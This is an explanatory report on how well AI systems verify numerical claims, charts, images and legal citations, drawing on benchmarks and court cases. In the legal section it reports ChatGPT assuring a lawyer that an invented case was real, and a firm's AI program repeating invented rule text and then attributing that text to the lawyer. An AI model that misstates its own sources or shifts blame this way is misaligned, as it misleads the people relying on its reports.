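The 74% does not translate into an error rate for claim verification, because the models in this experiment gave estimates rather than verdicts and every chat had the same four-source structure. But a system that retrieves several documents has to weigh them in much the same way. It could check each source's statistics separately before combining the sources, since the models did better on one message at a time, though Pradhan and Goley did not test this approach. A few lines of ordinary code would be enough to check a confidence interval, much as statcheck recalculates p-values.

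### Altered numbers

A simpler error is to misstate a sound source. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims from a collection of real numerical fact-checks, changed the numbers to make the claims false, and gave models each altered claim with the original evidence. The following year they repeated the test with newer models and, in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on altered claims. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "false", with the trained Qwen3-8B listed third.

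| Alteration | Example | GPT-5 (2025 test) | GPT-5.4 Pro (2026 test) | Trained Qwen3-8B (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | "30 million" becomes "10–15 million" | 92.0% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| Wrong approximation | "50 years" becomes "about 5 years" | 93.5% | 92.7% | 97.8% |
| Random number | "12 points" becomes "47 points" | 89.2% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Wrong number in words | "3.5%" becomes "thirty-five percent" | 86.4% | 86.1% | 98.6% |
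| Negated number | "5%" becomes "-5%" | 33.3% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Masked number | "3.5%" becomes "####" | 19.7% | 17.0% | 99.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0%, but it scored much higher than that on four of the six kinds of alteration and much lower on the other two, masked and negated claims. Weighted by the number of test claims of each kind, its average would be about 87% without the masked claims and about 90% without the negated ones as well.

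It is doubtful that a masked claim is false at all. "The unemployment rate was ####" doesn't state a rate, so the evidence cannot contradict it. Aarnes and Setty count it as false because the number is missing, but "not enough information" would be a better label, and their test allowed only "true" and "false". In the earlier test, they found that models often treated the symbols as a placeholder and answered "true", presumably because the rest of the sentence matched the evidence. This is a different mistake from accepting a wrong number, but it is still a poor answer, since a user might take it as confirming the masked number. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on every alteration except masking scored only 13% on masked claims, which suggests that a model has to learn the labelling rule and doesn't pick it up from training on other altered numbers.

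Errors on the negated claims are harder to excuse. If a company's earnings grew by 5%, a claim that they grew by -5% turns growth into decline, and a checker should catch that. Some models may be treating the minus sign as a stray hyphen, since writers would normally say earnings "fell by 5%". There were only 52 of these claims, so the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.4 Pro's 39% runs from roughly 26% to 52%, and the difference from GPT-5's 33% could easily be chance.

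GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted only 78% of the original, unaltered true claims, while it correctly rejected 95% of the original false ones. Its scores of 86% to 93% therefore look a little less impressive, because a model that leans towards "false" will get some altered claims right without comparing the numbers.

Prompting had a similar drawback in the 2025 test. Aarnes and Setty showed Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, a few examples of altered claims before asking for a verdict. Its score on negated numbers rose from 59% to 88%, but its score on unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%.

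Training on altered claims worked far better than prompting. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on unaltered claims, it scored 96% on unaltered true claims but below 13% on every kind of alteration. It had apparently learned to confirm familiar wording without comparing the numbers. After training on altered claims, it averaged 98.7% and still accepted 95% of the unaltered true claims. So a small, cheap model can overcome this weakness, at least on the kinds of alteration it was trained on.

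Aarnes and Setty found the limits of this training using another collection, in which the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on all six alterations scored 78% there, well below the 91% the model scored without special training. In one type of error, the trained version treated a figure of $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are close, which is the wrong test when a claim states a threshold. Many legal and policy claims state thresholds, such as an income limit or an emissions cap. After further training on both collections, the model scored 98% on each.

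Aarnes and Setty supplied the correct evidence in all of these tests, to separate judging a number from finding one. The 98.7% therefore shows how well a system can do after the search has succeeded. They did not test unit conversions, calculations with dates, or numbers in tables.

### Finding the right series and the right years

*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) left more of that work to the system. It contains 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations and 400 time series from Our World in Data, a website that compiles official and academic statistics. A time series records one quantity at regular intervals, such as a country's emissions each year. The system had to choose the relevant series, countries and years, then give a verdict. One possible verdict was that the evidence was conflicting or cherry-picked.

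Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 63.6% of the 280 test claims and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on 62.9%, a difference of two claims. About 54% of the claims in the collection are labelled "refuted", so a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored within ten points of either model.

Both models were much worse at choosing the data. Strong and Vlachos measured how well the model's chosen series matched those that human annotators had picked and how far the chosen years overlapped with the annotators', then multiplied the two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 25.8. The test may be somewhat harsh, because the annotators, unlike the models, could read the original fact-checking articles when they picked the data.

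Including or leaving out a single year can decide the verdict on a statistical claim. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, made a claim about Britain's emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini 2.5 Pro sensibly started in 1990 but stopped in 2019, and found support for the claim. The annotators and the original fact-checkers included 2020, when the pandemic hit the economy, and objected that Johnson had used outdated figures. The model's 30 years cover 97% of the annotators' 31, so leaving out 2020 would barely lower its score. Politicians choose convenient start and end dates on purpose, and a system that accepts the dates in a claim, or picks a conventional pair of its own, can endorse that choice.

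Tests from 2026 suggest that models have become very good at the simplest questions about time series. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning*, published in October, reports a system that scored 100% when comparing the averages of two series but answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly on a separate benchmark, Time-MQA. In June, *Towards Verifiable Agentic Data Science* tested models on series with irregularly spaced measurements. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 74% and 77%, slightly below a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Models did better at explicit numerical analysis when they could call calculation tools, but broader reasoning about change over time remained difficult. In these tests, models answer questions about a series they are given and do not check public claims, so the results cannot show how a current model would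 do on the Johnson example.

Many official datasets are too large for a model to read. Theologitis and colleagues built ClaimDB from 80 real databases, with an average of 4.6 million records behind each claim, so a model has to query the database and judge the claim from the results. The best of 30 models, GPT-5 mini, reached 82.7%, and more than half scored below 55%. All 30 were small or inexpensive models, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) also found it highly challenging to check claims against large statistical tables, using 78,503 machine-written claims. For small tables, having a model write the checking code can work very well. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which used tables of 15 rows, human annotators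 agreed with the best model's checks 97.5% of the time.

On ClaimDB, GPT-5 mini misjudged about 25% of the claims that the database supported, nearly always by labelling them as contradicted rather than answering "not enough information". It misjudged only about 5% of the claims that the database contradicted. It also gave a definite verdict on about 22% of the claims that the database could not settle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on about 32%. For example, the database could not settle a claim that most families in a small Californian town taught their children at home, because it held only school records.

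Few of these mistakes came from broken code. GPT-5 mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99% of the time. Theologitis and colleagues attribute the wrong verdicts mainly to how the models wrote their queries. A query can run and return a number even if it counts the wrong records or groups them by the wrong year.

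## How does verification fail on charts and images?

Before a system can check a claim against a chart, it has to turn the chart's shapes, colours and labels back into numbers. This step isn't needed with a database, which returns exact numbers, even when the query is for the wrong ones.

### The steps in reading a chart

*CLIMATEVIZ* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that England was warmer than Scotland in July. Suppose the evidence is a line chart of monthly temperatures, with one line for each country. The system first has to pick the right chart if the document contains several. It then has to match each colour to a country using the legend, find July on the horizontal axis and read both temperatures off the vertical axis before it can compare them and give a verdict.

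A mistake in reading a chart can reverse the verdict. The system may mix up the colours, or read a temperature from a second vertical axis that shows rainfall. If each line has a shaded band to show uncertainty and the bands overlap, the chart may not settle the claim, but a system that ignores the bands will still give a verdict.

Checking most claims about charts takes several steps. Of the 300 claims Su and colleagues examined, 76% compared points in time, 63% required reading an exact value and 13% involved uncertainty. Nearly four in five needed three or four kinds of reasoning. If errors at each step are independent, a system that gets each of four steps right 95% of the time will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

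The sample came from ClimateViz, a benchmark of 49,862 claims about 2,896 charts from bodies such as the UK Met Office. Volunteers wrote true claims about the charts, GPT-4o turned many of them into false or unanswerable ones, and experts checked the results. Human experts judged 89.3% of 150 claims correctly from the chart, and 92.7% of another 150 with a table of values that software had extracted from the chart.

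Most models did much worse. When they had to give only a verdict on the chart, the best, Gemini 2.5, scored 76.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 59.3%, but this rose to 84.6% when it also had to list the facts behind its verdict. Su and colleagues conclude that explanations help proprietary models, but when the models worked from the chart alone, only o3 clearly improved. Gemini 2.5 lost three points, GPT-4o barely changed, and two of the three open models lost 11 and 14 points. o3's score fell to 67.5% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

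Gemini 2.5 has the highest accuracy in the published results, 85.7%, on a version of the test that added the extracted table. That figure is doubtful because the average score over the three labels, reported beside it, is only 57.3, and the two can hardly both be right when the labels are this evenly balanced.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores reflect an earlier state of the technology. Su and colleagues warned at the time against relying on such outputs alone for critical decisions.

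### Tables and charts of the same data

ClimateViz can't show whether a model misread the chart or reasoned badly about the numbers. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Format Matters* by changing the format while keeping the numbers the same. They took 162 claims from computer science papers, each with a text table of results, and drew the same results as bar charts, line charts and two other variants. Then they gave 12 open models either the table or a chart.

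Eleven of the 12 models did worse with charts than with tables. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the strongest, scored 86.3 with tables and an average of 68.5 with charts. (The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to "supported" and "refuted".) Two master's students scored 94 with tables and 96 with charts, though on a sample of only 50 claims.

The gap was much smaller in a second collection, which started from existing charts instead of existing tables: Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 92.1 with tables and 90.1 with charts. Part of the first gap may therefore come from software charting tables that nobody meant to chart, although the students coped with those charts. In both collections, all 12 models did better with the chart and table together than with the chart alone, so it is worth giving the system the data behind a chart when it is available.

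Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, looked inside three of these open models to find out why charts were harder. Like Pradhan and Goley, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, in this case to predict the correct verdict. A model represents each small piece of its input as a list of numbers and produces its answer from the list at the last position. The researchers gave the classifiers first that last list alone and then an average of the lists at all positions.

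For bar charts, the averaged numbers were far more informative than those from the last position. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the classifier scored 88.9 with the average and 72.2 with the last position, where 50 is chance. In InternVL3-8B, a classifier using the average gave the right verdict on 82.7% of the claims, while the model itself was right on 56.2%. For tables, the last position was more informative. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models take in the chart's information but fail to pass it to the point where they form the answer.

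If that is right, sharper images would not help much, and the remedy might differ from model to model. When the models had to describe the chart before judging the claim, InternVL3-8B gained 4.6 points, but the two Qwen models lost 3.3 and 13.5. The Qwen models gave very little attention to the image just before answering, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that these models' descriptions were partly invented.

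The evidence is suggestive at best. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can find information the model never uses. The 162 claims also come from only 70 tables, so a classifier tested on one claim had often trained on others about the same chart. This may have made the charts look more informative than they were. Nobody outside the companies that make proprietary models can run this test on them.

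### Altered charts, in pairs and alone

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) then built *SciClaimEval*, a benchmark that comes closer to the case of a doctored exhibit in a report. Earlier benchmarks made false claims by editing true ones, which can leave clues in the wording, such as an added "not". For *SciClaimEval*, they edited the evidence instead. They took sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and kept those that a table or figure clearly supported. Annotators then changed the table or figure until it no longer supported the sentence, using edits such as altering values in table cells, swapping names in legends, flipping graphs and adding fake data points.

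Most claims appear twice, once with the genuine exhibit and once with an altered copy. The main metric counts a pair as correct only if the system judges the claim correctly against both exhibits, so random guessing would score 25%.

Fourteen teams entered a competition on this benchmark. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two best systems got 98.1% of the pairs right, but that the top six all used the pairing. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of the two best systems did this. The software paired exhibits by finding claims with identical wording. A model scored each exhibit from 0 to 1 for how well it supported the claim, and the software labelled the higher-scoring exhibit "supported" and the other "refuted".

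Suppose a model gives the genuine chart a score of 0.8 and the altered one 0.7. If it judges each chart separately, with a cut-off of 0.5, it marks both "supported" and misses the altered one. If it can use the fact that exactly one of the two is genuine, it picks the chart with the higher score and gets both right. The rules did not forbid using the pairing this way. Ho and colleagues call this a shortcoming of their design and plan to hide the pairing next time.

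Bao and colleagues also tested the models without the pairing. The table gives percentages for five of these models on the development set, which the teams used for practice. The last column comes from a separate task, in which the model was given both exhibits and had to choose the genuine one.

| Model | Both exhibits in a pair right, judged singly | Tables right | Figures right | Genuine exhibit chosen from two |
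|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.9 | 87.3 | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6 | 86.3 | 77.4 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.2 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 |

Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was the best single model at 74.4%. Whole systems did not do much better without the pairing, and the best one got 73.8% of the pairs right on the final test. The other winning team reported 82.7% on the development set, but its submitted runs included some human review.

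Bao and colleagues nearly published a much higher figure for Claude Fable 5. Their first calculation gave 99.4%, but they then found that their software had used the hidden pairing, the kind of leak they had set out to avoid, and had filled in answers where the model had returned none.

The pair score is too harsh a measure for somebody checking one exhibit, because it counts a pair as a failure even when one of the two verdicts was right. Claude Fable 5's verdicts on single exhibits were right about 86% of the time. That is close to a small human baseline, in which two pairs of graduate students and researchers, working on 80 exhibits, scored about 88 on tables and 90 on figures. The model also did nearly as well on figures as on tables, while the weakest open model had a 14-point gap on the same measure. The older finding that models read tables much better than charts no longer holds for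 the best models on this benchmark.

A combination of three models, none of them Fable 5, accepted about 19% of the altered exhibits and rejected about 10% of the genuine ones. It judged 253 of the 352 pairs correctly, marked both exhibits "supported" in 65 pairs and both "refuted" in 31, and reversed the verdicts in the other three. Even the best possible cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, raised the pair score by only half a point.

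An official reading a consultant's report normally has only one version of each chart. The scores near 98% do not apply here, because the official has no altered copy to compare and no guarantee that one of any two charts is false. If the chart came from a published source, the official can sometimes fetch the original and compare the two. But they may be identical, and a system that always rejects one of a pair would then reject a genuine chart. The order in which the charts are shown can also matter. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the genuine exhibit 97% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second.

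### A swapped legend

Suppose a line chart shows unemployment in two regions. The orange line, labelled "North", ends at 8%, and the blue line, labelled "South", ends at 5%. Somebody swaps the two names in the legend and changes nothing else. The chart still looks normal, but it now shows higher unemployment in the South. In one pair from SciClaimEval, swapping the names of two machine-learning methods changed only 0.3% of the pixels.

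How the altered chart affects the verdict depends on the claim. If the claim still says unemployment is higher in the North, the chart contradicts it, and a careful reader would answer "refuted" without suspecting the chart. But if the forger also rewrites the claim to say unemployment is higher in the South, the chart supports it. "Supported" is then the right verdict on that evidence, even though the claim is false. No person or model could detect the falsehood from the image alone, because the altered chart is internally consistent.

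SciClaimEval tests only the first situation, since its claims keep their original wording. Bao and colleagues do not distinguish the two situations when they attribute most of their remaining errors to swapped labels that "no image-only model can detect". The system only had to notice that the claim and the chart disagreed, which it could do even though, as they say, the image holds no trace of the edit.

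Their own results show that this was usually possible. With the pairing, their system got 89% of the swapped-legend pairs right, compared with about 50% if the image had held no useful information. In tests by Ho and colleagues, an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged each exhibit separately and got both right in 58% to 64% of such pairs, compared with 25% by chance. Some errors did come from flaws in the benchmark. In one pair, the annotator's edit made a p-value more significant, so the claim still held. But many of the other errors look like ordinary failures to read the legend.

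In the second situation, a checker needs evidence from outside the chart, such as the original publication or the underlying data. But when Bao and colleagues gave the models passages from the source paper as background, accuracy on the affected pairs fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. The passages described the original exhibit, so they supported the claim and drew attention away from the alteration.

Asking Claude Opus 4.8 whether the passage and the image agreed worked better. In one case it found a table cell of 80.52% where the paper's text gave 85.52%. But overall this check added at most 0.3 points. The software found a suitable passage for only about half of the pairs, and authors seldom state in the text which line on a chart is which.

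### Finding the flawed figure in a whole document

In all these tests, the system receives a claim and the chart or image to check it against, but a reader with a 40-page report first has to work out which figure is worth checking.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 31 complete research manuscripts. In each manuscript, a human peer reviewer had already found a conflict between the text and a figure or table. For example, one caption said that a setup took text as its input, but the diagram showed a photograph as the input. The models received no hint that anything was wrong and wrote ordinary reviews of the manuscripts.

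Of 1,445 reviews written by models, 60.6% mentioned the flawed exhibit, but only 3.3% identified the conflict. The mentions don't show that the models detected a problem, because the reviews mentioned the nearest exhibit without a flaw almost as often.

In a second run, Zhang and colleagues told the models which exhibit to look at, without saying that it had a flaw. The share of reviews that identified the conflict rose from 4.3% to 20.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 16% to 45%, and GPT-5.4 from 0% to 19%. An instruction to check for contradictions made no clear difference. Letting a model choose which exhibits to check did not help either. When asked to list the exhibits most central to the paper's claims, models included the flawed one in their top three in only about a third of runs.

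The true success rates are probably lower than these, because AI models graded the reviews and were lenient. Of 19 accepted reviews that two human auditors could judge, both auditors confirmed only ten. On the other hand, the models that wrote the reviews were not the newest. Zhang and colleagues used a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, only for grading.

A chatbot asked whether a report has any problems may therefore discuss its charts fluently without checking them against the text. Asking about one named figure at a time makes it more likely to catch a conflict, though most still went unnoticed.

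### Misleading design

A chart can also mislead even when every number in it is right. Suppose a bar chart compares 50 with 52 and its vertical axis starts at 49. The second bar is three times as tall as the first, but its value is only 4% higher. A system asked whether the figure rose from 50 to 52 should answer "supported", yet the reader may still think it tripled.

This fault is visible, so a system that looks at the axis can find it. The chart's information is also true, whereas a swapped legend makes the information false and leaves no sign of the error in the image.

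Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, collected 2,604 real charts to test whether software finds such faults. About 70% of the charts had at least one of 12 kinds of misleading design. The most common, in 32% of the charts, was a mismatch between the printed values and the sizes of the shapes, such as a bar drawn too tall for its label. Three-dimensional effects came next, followed by axes that do not start at zero. Rarer kinds included upside-down axes and two vertical axes with different scales on one chart.

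Tonglet and colleagues compared general multimodal models, such as o3 and GPT-4.1, with two kinds of purpose-built software: one that applied fixed rules to the axes, such as checking whether the numbers were evenly spaced, and a set of classifiers trained on artificial charts. The purpose-built software did better than the general models on artificial charts but worse on real ones, mainly because the component that read the axes had been trained on artificial charts and worked poorly on real ones. Tonglet and colleagues describe the task as still highly challenging. They also note that leading models reached high accuracy on part of an earlier collection when given a prompt by Das and Mueller, so the 2025 results may understate what current models can do.

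It isn't always clear what should count as misleading in a chart. The people who labelled many of these charts all had doctorates, yet they agreed only moderately on the kind of fault, with a kappa of 0.53. A rule against axes that start above zero makes sense for bar charts, because readers compare the lengths of the bars, but it would make a century of warming look almost flat on a line chart of global temperature in kelvin.

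The benchmark also leaves out charts that mislead only when paired with a particular claim, such as a well-drawn chart that starts in a year chosen to support the claim. A system could therefore pass every test and still fail to flag Boris Johnson's choice of dates.

### Photographs and video

Claims about a photograph are often about its origin, either that it shows a particular event or that a camera took it at all. The picture alone may not be enough to verify either claim. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood looks the same when its caption gives the wrong year.

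In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that it had tested several AI chatbots on fake content and false claims circulating online, and had counted 39 major errors over five months. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated image of a Ryanair cabin window said the image was real. Chatbots gave wrong answers even after Full Fact had published articles on the same material. The 39 errors include written claims as well as images, and the count doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that chatbots were still making such mistakes in 2026.

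The same problem appeared a year earlier in Google Lens, which searches the web for matches to a picture and can add an AI-written summary. After the stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, fact-checkers writing in The Independent ran pictures and clips that people had linked to the attack through it. The summary for one video of a confrontation on a train connected it to the attack, although the footage was unrelated and almost certainly AI-generated. The summary for another image described it as a scene from the stabbing, then gave otherwise correct details of the attack.

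Those correct details make the error harder to spot, because most of the summary will match the news a reader checks it against. Reports of an attack are evidence that it took place, but they can't show that a particular clip was filmed there. For that, a checker needs information about the clip itself, such as its earliest copy online or who recorded it.

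## What happens when automated checks are used in legal work?

A legal citation should be easier to check than a video clip because it states where to find its source. "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts, so anyone can open that volume and see which case is there. Courts have nevertheless dealt with false citations and similar fabrications in about two thousand cases since 2023. Usually, an AI model produced a fake case or quotation and the person who filed it never looked it up. In a smaller group of cases, which bear more directly on automated verification, the filer had asked software whether the law was right or believed that software had already checked it.

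### Asking a chatbot about its own answers

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was representing Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injured knee. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late, so Schwartz looked for precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the filing deadline. ChatGPT gave him cases, six of which did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

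Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal research services. Judge Castel's (2023) findings in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* do not establish that Schwartz filed the brief because he believed this answer. His first affidavit implied that the chatbot's assurance had misled him before he made his submissions. Two weeks later he declared that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May. By then, he said, he already suspected that the case was fake, and the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

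The chatbot's verdict was wrong every time Schwartz asked for it. He had also searched for the full text of Varghese, which was a better check, and failed to find it. At the hearing, he explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

Three years later, an AI program gave a lawyer in London much better warnings. A judge had asked Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior lawyer asked an AI program that the firm was piloting. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, reproduces much of the conversation. The program cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as the source of the power, but that rule contains no such power. When the lawyer asked for the rule's exact wording, the program made up a plausible text and advised checking it on the government's legislation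 website.

The lawyer asked again on the afternoon the letter was due. The program repeated the invented text, tried a search, and reported that it could not retrieve the rule. It then wrongly attributed the quotation to the lawyer. It last recommended checking at 2.42pm, and the lawyer sent the letter for filing at 2.51pm.

The program gave an answer even when it abstained. Each warning came with the same invented text and a statement that the text matched the program's general knowledge. A refusal without that text would have left the lawyer with nothing to paste into the letter, which is why a system that abstains when its evidence is weak should be safer than one that always answers.

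The program's verdict changed when the lawyer gave it better evidence. In April, after the judge had pointed out that the text did not exist, the program first suggested that it came from rule 12.37(8), which was also wrong. The lawyer then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and the program correctly reported that the wording was not in it. Even so, the lawyer used the program to draft a second letter, which presented the invented text as a "summary conclusion" from other provisions. Mullen made no final findings about the lawyer, who had given no statement. The Law Gazette reports that Mullen meant his ruling as a public admonishment of the firm and its senior lawyers, and that the firm referred itself to its regulator.

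### Checks that lawyers believed had happened

Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, a postal worker in California, sued her insurer, State Farm, and others after a fire made her home uninhabitable. In August 2026 her lawyers told the court that State Farm's filings cited cases that did not exist. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's lawyers, confirmed that eight filings contained seven invented cases, as well as wrong case names and false quotations. *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reported the admission, and the AI Incident Database records that the firm filed corrected versions.

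Robinson's explanation appears in CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, which quotes the court filings. She had used a legal AI platform called Irys, which she thought was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check". She wrote that she was mistaken.

So she seems to have relied on a verdict that no software gave. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa found that the platform's current documentation describes a separate function called Cite Check and a case search that uses CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The documentation doesn't show which functions Robinson had or switched on, but the mistake is easy to make because one product can write a brief, search for cases and check citations, and a polished draft looks the same whether or not anybody ran the check.

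A June 2025 brief by Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark case, cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and attributed false quotations to eight that did. He blamed his tools, telling another lawyer in the case that he had used several to format and cross-check citations, including the research service vLex, and that they "did not flag the inaccuracies". By his own account, these tools could not verify Westlaw citations, so the lack of a warning was not evidence that the citations were sound.

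Feldman's account is the closest to an example of a checking tool passing false citations, but it is weak evidence against the tools because Judge Failla called it a convoluted excuse in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, and Feldman later filed more false citations. He said one of them had crept in during "a final verification of the citation string".

### Three questions about every citation

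A complete citation check must establish whether the case exists, whether it says what the brief claims, and whether it is still good law. An automated tool may check only one of these.

Whether a cited case exists is the easiest thing to check. The page that ChatGPT gave for the fake case Varghese belongs to a real case, J.D. v. Azar, so a program that compares the name with the page can return a firm "refuted". The name and the citation both have to match, because either one alone can lead to a real case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one at the same citation. Feldman defended one false citation with a search result for a real case about credit reporting that had a similar name but a different citation.

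When a program checks a case citation, finding nothing is weaker evidence of an error than finding a different case on the cited page. Some genuine decisions never appear in printed reports, and a free database may lack them. "Not enough information" is the right verdict for those decisions, and a program that answers "refuted" will raise false alarms.

The databases can also be wrong. Castel attached a copy of the fake Varghese decision to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text and linked its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, but until then a search of either service could have returned the fake decision.

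Checking what a case says is harder than checking that it exists. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit dealt with an appeal brief drafted with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. Every authority the court questioned was real, so a check for existence alone would have passed them all. But three quotations in the brief appeared in none of the cited sources. The brief also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it.

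To catch a false quotation, software has to search the decision itself for the words, as Westlaw's Quick Check does. Feldman attributed a sentence to Castel's order in Mata that came from a law firm's article about the case. A system searching the open web would have found those words on a page about Mata and might have returned "supported".

To catch a false account of a ruling, a system has to judge from the text of the decision what the court held. General verification systems attempt the same inference from text to claim. A legal database supplies the text but does not make that inference.

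A case can exist and say what the brief claims but no longer be good law. Castel mentions a lawyer whom a court admonished in 1993 because the only decision he cited for an argument had been vacated on appeal. Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's check for this by tracking how later courts have treated each decision. Brinsa describes Irys's Cite Check as covering whether a case exists, whether the citation is accurate and whether the case is still good law. That description doesn't include whether the case supports the argument, which was the main problem in Farris.

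The best-known error rates come from a 2025 article, cited by UNC Law Library, in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research systems with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those systems write answers to legal questions, so the figures do not measure how often a citation checker passes a false citation or rejects a good one. The products may also have improved since. In June 2026 Goodman wrote in the Law Gazette that legal AI had no reliable accuracy statistics, because so much of the material is confidential. A firm choosing a checker would benefit from testing it on its own old briefs, with some false citations added.

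### How many false citations reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely quoted count. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December. The count was 1,598 on 9 June 2026. Vaquill AI (2026) reported 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States.

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The number of decisions can differ from the number of filings with invented material. A single order can deal with several briefs, and the State Farm lawyers' seven invented cases appeared in eight filings. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

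The research services Lexis and Westlaw count more narrowly than Charlotin. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had attached a notice about suspect citations to 889 American decisions and Westlaw had done so for 797, while Charlotin's American total was about 1,058.

All these totals leave out false citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about. No one can calculate an error rate from them either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Still, the recorded numbers have risen steeply. Vaquill AI counted American entries involving a lawyer in Charlotin's data and found four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves account for more entries than lawyers do, 885 against 587.

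The figures contain very little information about failed checks. For most of the American lawyers, the database doesn't even identify the AI tool that produced the false material. In the 117 entries that name one, ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) describes one such case, in which eight fake citations came from a leading research tool.

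### Judges who had to correct their own decisions

Two American federal judges withdrew or replaced flawed decisions in July 2025. Judge Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law limiting how schools teach diversity. His order misquoted state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. In New Jersey, Judge Neals withdrew a securities decision that contained false quotations and said courts had denied motions that they had granted. A law school intern had used ChatGPT to research the decision.

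Neither judge relied on a wrong verdict from a checker. Wingate wrote that his staff had posted a draft that had not gone through final review. The Washington Times (2025) reports him saying that the draft should have passed through a citation-checking tool, among other steps. In a footnote to his letter, he added that the tool incorporates AI and that his law clerks verify its output. The check his staff skipped might have caught the misquoted statute, but a citation checker is not designed to detect that a named person is not a party. Somebody has to compare the order with the case file to find that error.

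In both cases the defendants' lawyers spotted the mistakes. Neals responded by banning AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by using AI.

### What software has caught

Plain searches exposed many of the false citations described here. Avianca's lawyers could not locate most of the cases cited against them, and Castel's court repeated the search with the same result. Mullen looked up rule 12.37(5) online and ran a word search for the quoted phrases. Failla used Google to trace Feldman's false quotation from Mata. Each search compared exact words or numbers with a record, and a person then read the results, so none of this required advanced AI.

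Newer tools automate more of the work. Charlotin has built PelAIkan, a reference checker that also looks for invented material, and he attaches its reports to some entries in his database. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a warning symbol for decisions that mention suspect citations. It planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the citation, case name, quotation or holding was false. This detail is more useful than a single "invalid" label because a wrong page number and an invented ruling need different corrections.

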